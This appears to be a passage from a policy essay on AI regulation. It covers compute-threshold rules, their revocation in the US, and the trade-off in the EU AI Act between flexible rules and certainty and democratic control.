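President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. California's legislators later used the same threshold in S.B. 53, a state law that a president cannot revoke.

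The AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports had an even shorter life. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office, and companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department didn't formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months with little effect. The case shows that officials don't always have to change a rule's text to end its effect, though it wasn't policy drift, because they openly chose to abandon the rule.

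A successor could revoke Trump's June 2026 order on testing frontier models just as easily. Speed helps in an emergency, but a company that expects a rule to last only until the next election has less reason to spend money complying with it.

### Flexibility, certainty and democratic control

The European Commission calls the AI Act "easy and quick to adapt" on its *Scope and objectives* page, but companies may not see that as a benefit. *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that some companies slowed their compliance spending after the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, months before Parliament and the Council agreed to the delay. A proposal can therefore change what companies do even if it never becomes law. It also penalises companies that prepared early, though experts told Bertuzzi that early preparation still brought advantages.

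Dickinson argues that legislators should mostly avoid writing rules for particular technologies, because they can't predict how AI will develop, large companies shape technical rules to suit themselves, and long-standing laws on fraud and negligence already apply to new inventions. General laws also drift less, because a standard like negligence isn't tied to a number of computing operations. But courts usually apply these laws after someone has been hurt, so they are a poor substitute for safety testing if the harm could be catastrophic.

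Kolt and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that officials should act early and keep adjusting the rules, because it may be too late to intervene by the time officials understand what an AI system can do. They acknowledge that the EU's AI Act doesn't specify what evidence would lead to a change in its list of high-risk uses, but think some vagueness is useful because nobody can write a rule for every possible development.

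Adjustable rules give more power to Commission officials and agencies' technical staff, whom voters can't easily remove. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this problem. Uuk reports that nearly a thousand participants helped to draft it, and sees it as a way to update what developers should do without reopening the law. However, broad participation isn't the same as a vote, and companies can refuse to sign. Parliament and the Council have also been selective about the power they give away. In the Digital Omnibus, for example, they insisted on fixed dates.

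Automatic updating, like linking the minimum wage to inflation, would avoid both official discretion and repeated votes, but agreeing on the rate is difficult. If two thresholds started equal and one fell twofold a year and the other tenfold, the first would be 125 times as high as the second after three years. Both rates are within Epoch AI's range. A wrong formula could be as hard to repeal as any other part of a law.

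It would be more practical for legislators to set the main duties and for a regulator to raise or lower the threshold on published dates, with published reasons, unless the legislature objects. The EU already has most of this, but it has no set dates and the Commission is unwilling to use its power. Even a well-run process might work only for a time, since Barnett points out that if a single consumer graphics chip could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments probably couldn't enforce a compute threshold at any level.
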